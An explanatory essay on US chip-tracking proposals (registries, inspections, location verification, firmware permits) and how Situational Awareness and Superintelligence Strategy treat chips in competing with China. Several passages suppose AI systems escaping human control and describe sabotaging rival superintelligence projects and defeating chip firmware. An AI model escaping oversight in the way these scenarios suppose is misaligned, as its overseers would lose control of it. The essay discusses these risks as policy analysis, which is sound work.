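# Chip tracking in United States strategies for AI dominance over China

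## What chip tracking is and which controls it serves

Chip tracking is any means of knowing where AI chips are and who holds them. AI chips are processors, such as Nvidia's H100, built to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and most American tracking proposals aim to enforce those restrictions after a chip is sold. The methods range from keeping a ledger of sales to getting a coded reply from the chip itself. In early December 2026 Congress was considering bills that would require location trackers on some chips, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Days earlier Nvidia had said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, as Reuters reported in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb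 China's access to AI chips*.

### Why strategists start with chips

A developer of advanced AI needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the processing power that AI chips supply in data centers. Compute is harder to move across borders than algorithms, which can be emailed, because ten thousand chips need crates, trucks and a building with a very large power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from this difference in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats advanced AI as a matter of national security. They propose that governments handle advanced AI chips the way they handle enriched uranium, arguing that both take intricate manufacturing and that the quantity someone holds largely determines what they can do with it.

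Very few firms can make the chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Other chokepoints in the supply chain are in the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan. This concentration gives Washington leverage, but CSIS (2025) warned that unilateral controls have limited effect while allies hold those chokepoints.

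Training a leading AI model also takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who report a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's compute and its score on standard benchmarks. That correlation is across many models, so it doesn't show how much a shortage would hold back a single laboratory that uses chips efficiently. Still, if frontier training takes that many chips, a government that wants to restrict it can concentrate on large shipments and large buildings, and can tolerate losing track of a few chips.

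Unlike enriched uranium, a chip can be used remotely, and this difference matters a good deal for tracking. The owner can rent out the chip's computing power over the internet, so a company in China can use a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

### US chip controls from 2022 to May 2025

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods or technology to a country or buyer without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it issued a rule that required a license to export Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that BIS used a type of rule it could enforce before the public comment period ended, so that buyers could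 not stockpile first.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with a slower link between chips, which fell just under the new thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 BIS revised the rule to take account of a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. The revision also required licenses worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China.

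The third step was a plan for the whole world. On January 15, 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 partner countries needed no license.
- Most other countries could receive chips through data centers that BIS had approved in advance, up to a ceiling on total computing power for each company in each country.
- China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption that BIS would refuse.

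Such a ceiling works only if someone counts the chips, so the rule would have made their location a matter for regulators across most of the world.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced its withdrawal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau objected that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. It told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The China controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in place, although policy on what Nvidia may sell to China has shifted since. The withdrawal ended the scheme for counting compute in third countries. Most smuggling begins in those countries, according to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy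 and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### What BIS can learn from a license

BIS reviews each application with the departments of Defense, Energy and State, then issues the license, according to GAO. An application names a product, a destination and a user, and BIS assesses those statements before anything ships. A year later the buyer may have moved the server, sold it or gone out of business. The law requires a new authorization for many onward transfers, but a buyer who means to divert chips will not apply for one. The exporter's duty to find out what happens to the chips is also limited. BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt a closer look at a customer, but a "knowledge" standard limits a company's liability for what its customers do later, according to the Congressional Research Service.

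The quality of the original decision also varies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that officials before the Trump administration had "rubber-stamped" licenses even for sensitive technologies (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He was criticizing his predecessors while asking for money, so his claim calls for some caution.

To learn more than the paperwork contains, BIS conducts end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries about the buyer made either before it grants a license or after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officers conduct checks after arrival, called post-shipment verifications, on less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. This figure gives only a rough sense of scale for AI chips, because it covers all kinds of goods and excludes third countries. BIS had 12 export control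 officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), and its fiscal 2027 budget request would increase the number from 25 to over 65, according to Mondaq. Avellar (2026) judges in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide for policymakers, that even the full $450 million in that request would leave the bureau short of resources. BIS has also had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China at all.

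### Records, inspections and signals

Methods of chip tracking fall into three forms. The Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject, leaves room for all of them: the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. (A legal attestation is a company's formal statement. In the technical literature attestation usually means something else, a cryptographic reply by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software, and that is the sense used from here on.)

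**Records of sale and transfer** are the cheapest and most familiar form. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers of high-end chips apply for licenses that identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers, and that companies with a good track record be allowed to skip the license if they report every resale or move. A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have allowed the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of each covered product with its location and current user. Officials can use such records to learn where a chip should be and whom to ask about it, but the records depend on honest filing. Exporters can add some protection by checking a buyer's ownership against corporate filings before a sale, though Avellar notes that this cannot monitor buyers afterwards.

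In a **physical inspection**, an inspector compares the chips in the racks with the declared inventory. This works even in a data center with no internet connection, where no remote signal would arrive. The visits take labor and money, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports. A video walkthrough directed by an auditor costs less but is easier to stage, especially with AI-generated footage. An inspection shows only what was in the building that day. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras to cover the time between visits.

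**Signals from the chip** can indicate its location between visits. The method that has drawn the most attention uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, which sends the chip a message and times the authenticated reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper bound on the chip's distance from the server. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a check to place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify a country but far too coarse to identify a building. The check works only while the chip has power and a connection. The result also has to be compared with existing records, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends pairing the check with a central chip registry.

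Avellar separates three things a regulator might want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and for what. Signals provide evidence only of the chip's location. Records and inspections can help identify the user. The purpose is much harder to establish, so Avellar resorts to comparing the customer's declared use with public information about its business.

### One server from factory to resale

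A hypothetical server contains eight advanced AI chips, and BIS has licensed its export to a data center company in Malaysia. The maker records each chip's serial number in a registry at the factory. Before the sale, the exporter checks who owns the buyer. This check might reveal a restricted Chinese parent company, but in this example the buyer passes.

For the next few weeks, the server sits in a container and then in a warehouse. Its chips have no power, so nobody can check their location by timing a reply from them, and inspectors have no data center to visit. The shipping paperwork is the only way to track the server. If thieves or a dishonest freight agent took it during this time, the first sign would be a missing delivery confirmation.

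The data center switches the server on, and its chips begin responding to a landmark server in the region quickly enough to be consistent with being in Malaysia. In the third month, an inspector visits and matches eight serial numbers to the registry. At this stage, there are no discrepancies between the registry, the inspection and the response times.

In the ninth month, the buyer sells the server to a distributor, who relabels it and ships it to China, and then the buyer's company disappears. Grunewald described much the same sequence to Transformer as the usual pattern. Nobody files a transfer, so the registry continues to list the server in Malaysia until an official asks for the next certification and gets no answer. An inspector wouldn't find the empty rack until the next visit, which may not happen.

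The signal stops the day somebody unplugs the server. This is the earliest warning available, but a rather weak one, because the signal also stops when a server breaks or its owner takes it down for repair. If the new owner connects the server to the internet in China and it responds, the delay should be too long for a chip in Malaysia, which is better evidence. A careful smuggler would keep the server offline, and somebody would then have to decide whether the missing signal alone justifies sending an inspector.

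If the Malaysian company instead kept the server and rented it by the hour to an AI developer in China, the registry, the inspector and the signal would all correctly place the server at its licensed location. Location tracking does not address this practice, known as remote access. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate it. That bill was also pending in early December 2026, according to The Standard.

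### Denying, tracking, disabling and limiting

Arguments about chips often run four policies together.

Export controls deny chips by blocking their sale. This can work with no tracking beyond ordinary paperwork, at least until resale begins to undermine the controls.

Chip tracking provides information but does not disable chips. A diverted server that fails a location check still runs as fast as before, and any response depends on investigators, courts and the exporter's willingness to cut off a customer. Tracking can also be a reason to sell more chips. The sponsors argued in their July 2025 draft that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to more countries.

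Disabling a chip means making it stop working, or work less well, when it is in the wrong place or lacks permission. Hendrycks and colleagues propose, alongside tracking, that a chip could shut down outside an authorized area or whenever it fails to obtain a periodic cryptographic authorization. Disabling is easy to confuse with tracking. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, for example, lists geofencing, which restricts what a chip can do outside a boundary, among the methods of tracking. The distinction matters commercially because foreign customers have much more to fear from a remote off-switch than from a location check. The July 2025 draft stated that nothing in it directed the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, but this did not prohibit the Secretary from requiring them. The bill as it stood in November 2026 would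 still only show where chips are, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). One of the bill's cosponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require each advanced chip to have a verified license to operate.

A limit on what may be trained is a different kind of rule, because it can apply to a buyer whose chips are where they should be. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that would need explicit authorization to join a larger network, or to switch from running finished models to training new ones. Strict enough limits would amount to a capability cap, which restricts how powerful an AI system anyone may build, including the country that imposes it. The diffusion rule controlled the export of a closed model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, if the developer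 had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. That threshold was not a capability cap, because an American company could still train a model of any size at home.

To keep chips out of China, American officials mainly have to know that a chip has not gone there, but to enforce a general cap they would need to account for chips everywhere, including in American data centers, and know something about the work those chips are doing. Avellar suggests that methods built for export controls could later help monitor international agreements on AI. The equipment might carry over fairly well, but the United States would have to accept inspection of its own chips.

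## Situational Awareness: a lead that rests on guarded secrets more than on tracked chips

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and would be smarter than any human by the end of the decade. He had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. By his own account, OpenAI dismissed him that spring after he sent its board a memo about security. He now runs an investment fund. Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an assessment of the essay's forecasts, that many of the fund's trades would gain from policies he advocates. The essay is largely about how the United States can stay ahead of China, but chip tracking plays almost no part in its plan.

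### The case for a healthy lead

The argument depends on what he calls an intelligence explosion. He expects that once AI systems can do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies will make a decade of algorithmic progress in about a year. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans. A country that used it to develop weapons could make decades of military progress in a few years.

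In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner (2024) compares a country with a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition in the Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it defeated an army of similar size in 100 hours of ground fighting. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let a country locate and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines before they could fire. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. This is guesswork about technology nobody has built, and he concedes that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could slow things down. The rest of the argument is uncertain too, because a few months matter this much only if progress is extremely fast.

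Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead in capability, measured in time, partly for the sake of safety. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that it still controlled its systems, or move a large share of its compute to safety research. With a two-month lead, he expects it would race on without checking, for fear that China would get there first. A long lead permits caution but doesn't guarantee it. He hopes a government project would take such decisions more seriously than competing startups would, but admits he is not confident of its competence.

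Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and a nonproliferation regime. He expects them to agree because they would know they had lost, and he prefers a deal to provoking a last-ditch attempt to sabotage the Western effort.

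### What China would pay for its own chips

He calls the export controls "a huge deal" and praises the government's foresight in imposing them, but he doubts that they can keep China out of the race. He notes that China can already make chips on a 7nm process, an older generation of chipmaking that Nvidia used for its A100, and he thinks 7nm is good enough.

Huawei's Ascend 910B, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes on its 7nm process, cost about 120,000 yuan ($17,000) and performed about as well as an A100. An H100 performed roughly three times as well as an A100 and sold for $20,000 to $25,000. A Chinese developer would therefore need three 910Bs, at a total of $51,000, to match one H100. That is 2.0 to 2.6 times the price, which Situational Awareness rounds to two to three times.

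The penalty is smaller for a whole data center, because chips make up only 50 to 60 percent of its cost. If chips cost three times as much and nothing else changed, the data center would cost 2.0 to 2.2 times as much. He expects the real increase to be far smaller, because most of what Nvidia charges is margin. Making the processor accounts for less than 5 percent of the price, or less than 20 percent with memory and packaging. If those manufacturing costs tripled while the seller's margin stayed the same in dollars, the chip's price would rise by at most 40 percent and the data center's cost by at most 24 percent. Even a tenfold increase in manufacturing costs would only about double the cost of the data center, which he thinks China could afford. He acknowledges that these estimates leave out the extra electricity and networking that a larger number of weaker chips would need.

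They also don't show how many chips China could make. He calls the number of 7nm chips that SMIC could produce "a critical open question" and notes that experts dispute its yield, the share of chips that come out usable. The 910B also depended on Western high-bandwidth memory, which the controls did not yet cover. He answers that China could devote all its 7nm capacity to AI chips and import other chips from the West. That may be right, but he gives no production figure to support it.

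### Electricity as the tighter limit

Aschenbrenner's other reason for giving chips a secondary role is electricity. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), he projects the growth of the largest training clusters by assuming that they grow tenfold every two years and need about one kilowatt per H100 equivalent.

| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $500 million |
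| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Billions |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | Over $1 trillion |

The 2030 cluster would take more than 20 percent of US electricity production, which had grown by barely 5 percent in a decade. In the same decade, China added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. *Situational Awareness* concludes that China might outbuild the United States.

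Situational Awareness treats chips as an easier problem than power because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) could produce enough for the trillion-dollar cluster in about a year if it made nothing else. But export controls are meant to deny China this supply. At the paper's rate of three 910Bs to one H100, SMIC would have to make about 30 million 910Bs for a Chinese version of the 2028 cluster. Power may well be the limit for an American company that can buy from Nvidia, but a Chinese company would run out of chips first.

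### Secrets worth more than chips

Aschenbrenner's *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) calls protecting American algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques for training better models, "a much bigger deal than export controls on compute." He estimates that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, while the secrets could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He bases the larger figures on an estimate that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes roughly a third as much compute as the year before. At that rate, a laboratory with a two-year lead in algorithms needs a tenth of its rival's compute, and one with a four-year lead needs a hundredth.

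He also worries about the theft of model weights, though more for the future. In his view, stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China. He most fears that China will steal a model that can do AI research just before an intelligence explosion, which would let China start its own.

For the near term, *Situational Awareness* recommends the kind of precautions that secretive trading firms already take. Later, it calls for data centers with no outside network connection, vetted researchers working in secure government-style facilities, regular test attacks by the National Security Agency, and close scrutiny of the hardware supply chain. This scrutiny is the closest the paper comes to chip tracking, but it is meant to protect models from theft and would not show where exported chips had gone.

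Laboratories are far from the security his program calls for. Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 might withstand the most capable states. The post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that companies are far from that standard and warns that reaching it would slow both safety research and work on capabilities. In the talk *Security*, the co-lead of a cross-industry task force of about 40 people said the group hopes to give US laboratories the option of the highest level of security within three years.

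The location of American data centers does matter in Situational Awareness, which argues that companies should build the largest clusters in the United States or in close democratic allies. Above all, it opposes building them in the Gulf monarchies, where a host government could seize the hardware or someone with physical access could steal the weights. It compares foreign chip factories to foreign uranium deposits, and foreign AGI data centers to nuclear weapons built and stored abroad. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match human experts across most mental work.) A company knows where its own data center is, so this policy doesn't require the chips to report their location.

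Aschenbrenner proposes no chip registry, location verification or end-use checks in his chapters on China, laboratory security, the trillion-dollar cluster and the government project. The closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), also proposes none of these. It calls for more American power production, data centers on American soil and better security, and rejects a pause in development.

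### Where the plan would still need tracking

Some of what Situational Awareness proposes would be hard to do without chip tracking. It supports export controls, which are weakened when chips are resold through third countries. Chips would also matter if China stole a model capable of AI research, because the number of copies it could run would depend on how many chips it had. Keeping chips out of China would therefore limit the damage from a security failure, which is an argument for tracking that the paper does not make.

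The plan's greatest need for chip tracking would come at its end. In *The Project* (2024), Aschenbrenner models the offer to other countries on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries that joined would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on technology with military uses. The United States would enforce the arrangement if necessary, but Aschenbrenner names no method of verification. He also wants tools to shut down rogue superintelligences that emerge from other countries' careless projects. Someone would have to find those projects first, and an obvious way is to look for large collections of chips.

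Dubach sees a deeper problem. Nuclear controls worked because governments could keep hold of the uranium-235 or plutonium-239 that a bomb needs, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them without limit. This objection is persuasive against controls on weights and secrets, but weaker against controls on chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues liken to enriched uranium for this purpose.

### Could an earlier treaty hold?

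Aschenbrenner dismisses the idea of agreeing on limits with China before either side has won, because he thinks "breakout" would be too easy. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a country could gain everything by secretly starting a crash program, and each side would fear that the other already had. He compares an AI treaty to a world with no nuclear weapons, where the first country to rebuild a few could threaten everyone else. He contrasts this with the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals fairly safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a crash program by one would not have left the other defenseless.

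Some critics answer that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this argument about his language of national security. The commentator Richard Hanania argues more specifically that Chinese officials often take their cues from the West, so they may come to see AI as a military contest because Washington does. He points to genetic engineering, where Western governments never declared a race and China sentenced the scientist who made the first gene-edited baby to three years in prison. So Hanania is more hopeful than most about an agreement to slow down AI research. His argument concerns whether China would sign such an agreement, but not what would happen if it signed and cheated.

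A better reply to the claim that breakout would be easy is that chip tracking could expose it, because frontier clusters would be so large. Situational Awareness projects that a frontier training cluster in 2028 would have 10 million H100 equivalents and draw as much power as a small or medium US state. Inspectors with a good record of the world's advanced chips would have a fair chance of noticing that so many were missing. A government that expected to be caught within weeks would have less reason to attempt breakout, and its rivals would have time to restart their own programs.

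The reply weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a hidden cluster too small to worry about today could be large enough in two or three years. A country that cheats might not even need hidden chips, since it could switch declared ones from serving customers to training a new model. Location verification would not detect the switch, because the chips would not move. A treaty would need inspectors who could tell what the chips were doing and raise the alarm with months to spare. His argument is strong against a treaty that depends on promises, but how well it applies to one with thorough inspection depends on technology he never examines.

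### How the forecasts have fared

The forecast about electricity has held up best. By May 2026, Dubach reports, the wait for large gas turbines had reached six years and manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. Meta had ordered ten gas plants for one planned data center project. This is good evidence of a power shortage in the United States, but it doesn't show that China has built larger AI clusters, which would also require chips.

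American policy on where to build AI data centers went against the advice in Situational Awareness. In November 2025, the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to two Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia. The administration also loosened controls on chip exports to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in exchange for a 25 percent charge, and a January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

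His claim that 7nm is enough has not been properly tested, because Chinese developers have not had to rely on it. DeepSeek's success with the H800 shows what a capable team can do with somewhat restricted Nvidia chips, but it is little evidence of whether Huawei's chips could replace them at scale. Knowing how many competitive chips China can make in a year would settle the matter.

The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US government might secure a superintelligence program, describes all the frontier laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, but that judgment doesn't identify a stolen breakthrough. Dubach concludes that China instead caught up through published papers and reverse engineering.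 He cites DeepSeek's R1, which in January 2025 matched the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1 on a much smaller budget. His evidence doesn't rule out theft, since successful spying would leave little public trace. But if outsiders can work out the methods, guarding them delays China less than the essay assumed.

The spread of open models, whose weights anyone can download, supports the same conclusion. Aschenbrenner expected them to trail the frontier by a couple of years. A self-published scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates his prediction that they would fade as the essay's clearest miss. The essay treated an American lead in algorithms as equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute, and the export controls as equivalent to perhaps three times as much. If that lead lasts months instead of years, it is worth much less. With algorithms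 improving by half an order of magnitude a year, a six-month lead would be equivalent to about twice as much compute, and a one-year lead to about three times as much. Chips would then matter at least as much as secrets, and the effectiveness of the export controls would matter a good deal more than he allowed.

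## Superintelligence Strategy: accounting for every advanced chip

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, gives chips a much larger role than Aschenbrenner's essay did nine months earlier. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could overturn the balance of power, but they expect rivals to sabotage any American attempt to develop it alone. They want governments to track high-end AI chips, and the main reason they give is to keep those chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

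### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The first pillar of the strategy is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape its control, rivals would disable the project to protect themselves. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025) describes ways to disable an artificial superintelligence (ASI) project, from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging a data center. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this standoff is already forming. To make it more stable, they want states to state clearly how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

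Threats of this kind work poorly against terrorists, so the second pillar, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments and companies would secure the chips, protect the weights of the most advanced models and build safeguards against malicious use into AI products. Chip tracking is part of securing the chips, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls compute security.

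Under the third pillar, competitiveness, the United States would build national strength by manufacturing high-end chips at home in case it lost its supply from Taiwan, bringing AI into its armed forces and writing legal rules for AI agents.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its plan the Multipolar Strategy because it assumes that several powers will go on having advanced AI, and it rejects an American bid for monopoly. Hendrycks argues that rivals could easily find and target the data centers of an "AI Manhattan Project," and that it would struggle to keep secrets because many researchers at American laboratories have backgrounds and family in rival nations. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's plan to win first with a government project and negotiate afterwards. Hendrycks also asks for less security at the laboratories than Aschenbrenner does. On a five-level scale, he would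 aim for level three or four, which should stop terrorists and disloyal employees. He considers level five, which is meant to stop a superpower, daunting and much less important.

### From the first sale to the scrapyard

In "Superintelligence Strategy," compute security begins with records. Each chip sale would require a license, though trusted firms could instead notify officials whenever they resell or move chips. Officials could then keep track of each chip after it is sold, whereas today they mostly judge the buyer at the time of sale.

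*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for more inspectors and tamper-evident cameras to check this account against the chips installed in data centers. Satellites would search for undeclared data centers, and inspectors would follow up on the ground. When a chip wore out or became obsolete, someone would have to verify its disposal, as inspectors do with chemical weapons, so that it couldn't be resold.

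The number of missing chips is the number sold minus both those that inspectors and cameras can find and those with proof of disposal. An appendix to the paper includes chips "with location unknown" among its measures of progress.

Suppose a registry lists one million chips. Inspectors and cameras account for 970,000 of them, and disposal records account for another 20,000. The remaining 10,000 are only 1 percent of the total, but that is about the size Aschenbrenner gave for the largest training cluster of 2022. The missing chips matter little if they are scattered among hundreds of careless owners, but a great deal if one buyer has them all. Officials can't tell which is true from the total alone, so they would need the transfer notices to see whether the missing chips trace back to the same few companies.

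Satellite images can show a building with its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, but they are unlikely to reveal a few hundred chips in an ordinary office block. Inspectors need permission to enter, and BIS has had difficulty getting it in China even for licensed goods. The bureau also has too few officers overseas to make many unannounced visits.

### Chips that need permission to run

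The paper's section on firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, proposes measures beyond record-keeping. The mildest is the location check with landmark servers, which engineers have demonstrated on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes that chips stop working if they cross a forbidden border. A smuggler could try to get around this by keeping a chip offline, where it can't determine its location. Periodic authorization counters that, because an offline chip would work only until its current cryptographic permit expired.

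Requiring chips to renew their permits is a much stronger measure than location verification, because a chip without a renewed permit stops working before anyone has to investigate. It also has larger drawbacks. A legitimate data center that stays offline for security would need another way to renew, perhaps an inspector who brings the permits in person. The issuer could also shut down a foreign customer's hospital or bank by refusing to renew, and a thief who stole the issuer's signing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely.

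The smuggler also holds the chip, possibly for years, and can try to replace the firmware or block updates. A gang that defeats the protection on one chip may not have a cheap way to do it on ten thousand, but a state with its own chip industry might. Firmware therefore suits the stated purpose of keeping chips from terrorists better than it suits keeping them from China. Inspections would still be useful because an inspector can look for signs that someone has opened or altered the hardware.

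### How far the comparison with uranium goes

The comparison between advanced chips and enriched uranium is strongest for production. Few organizations can make either, but using them is comparatively easy, so it makes sense to apply controls before they spread.

Chips are in one way easier to account for than uranium, because each chip has a serial number and is either in the rack or not. A plant that processes uranium handles it as powder, gas and liquid, and some sticks to the pipes, so inspectors always have to allow for measurement error.

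The comparison between chips and uranium is weaker on civilian use. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 percent. An inspector can measure the difference, and few businesses need weapons-grade uranium. The same chip, however, can serve a shopping website or help design a pathogen, so no similar measurement can separate safe chips from dangerous ones. US officials have tried to create a less dangerous grade of chip by limiting the performance of exports, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed products to fit just under the limit.

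The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a defense think tank, makes a related objection. It argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs. NIPP was criticizing statements by the American and Chinese governments, not "Superintelligence Strategy". Much of the paper's plan is compatible with the objection, because NIPP names compute as one of those inputs and chips can be counted. But the objection does count against going further and treating chip counts like warhead counts.

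Remote access, which has no counterpart for uranium, is a larger problem. American law has begun to address it by regulating customers. Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required a license for some chip exports to foreign data centers that provide a large amount of compute to firms based in China, as Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The rule can also apply to chips already on site. The White House has added provisions on the same problem to the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on congressional oversight of chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A terrorist who rented a few servers under a false name would probably be harder to catch than a large Chinese company, and only the cloud provider could notice.

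Chips also age differently from uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stolen kilogram will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is today, whereas a chip falls behind the newest models within a few years. This is reassuring in a race with China, which depends on how the two countries' chips compare. It is much less reassuring for terrorism, because the compute needed to reach a given dangerous capability falls as algorithms improve. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 320 of the same chips in three years, so old chips would become more useful to a terrorist group over time. The paper's rule on verified disposal is therefore more useful for its stated purpose than it might seem.

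The same trend makes it hard to say how many missing chips are too many. For highly enriched uranium, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the approximate amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. Nobody has an equivalent figure for chips, and anyone who produced one would have to keep lowering it. A group that had the weights of a dangerous model might need only a server or two to run it.

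### What a 95 percent correlation can show

Hendrycks and colleagues support controlling chips by citing a correlation of over 95 percent between compute and benchmark scores. This sounds close to a claim that compute decides everything, so it needs careful interpretation.

A correlation of 0.95 means that compute accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in scores among the models compared, because 0.95 squared is roughly 0.90. The importance of the other 10 percent depends on how widely the models differed in compute. Researchers usually compare compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase. If the models in a sample were spread evenly over six such steps, with the largest using a million times as much compute as the smallest, a model one standard deviation above the trend line would score as well as a typical model with nearly four times its compute.

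That leaves plenty of room for skill to matter. Aschenbrenner estimated that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, and a difference of that size would be lost in the ordinary scatter around the line. A hundredfold difference would stand out, because in the same hypothetical sample it would put a developer about three and a half standard deviations behind. So the correlation is decent evidence that a smuggling ring with a few hundred chips won't train a frontier model, but weak evidence about whether a well-run Chinese company with a third of an American rival's compute would fall noticeably behind.

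Factors other than compute may explain some of the correlation. The laboratories with the most chips also tend to have the best engineers and data, and newer models benefit from both larger training runs and better algorithms. A comparison across models can therefore overstate the effect of compute.

If the purpose is to stop terrorists, my larger doubt is whether the figure measures the relevant compute. It relates benchmark scores to the compute used in training, while a registry counts the chips someone possesses. A group that downloads an open model or steals a closed one doesn't have to train it. Its capabilities then depend on the chips it has for running the model, which the figure doesn't address.

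### Whose chips is the program meant to stop?

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks says *Superintelligence Strategy* concentrates on denying compute to rogue states and non-state groups such as terrorists, though readers often take it for a plan to keep China down. He treats preventing powerful states from acquiring or using compute as a separate goal, which he calls "worth considering." He thinks every major power could support the narrower aim. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its own fissile material, and for the same reason it should want China to keep track of its own chips.

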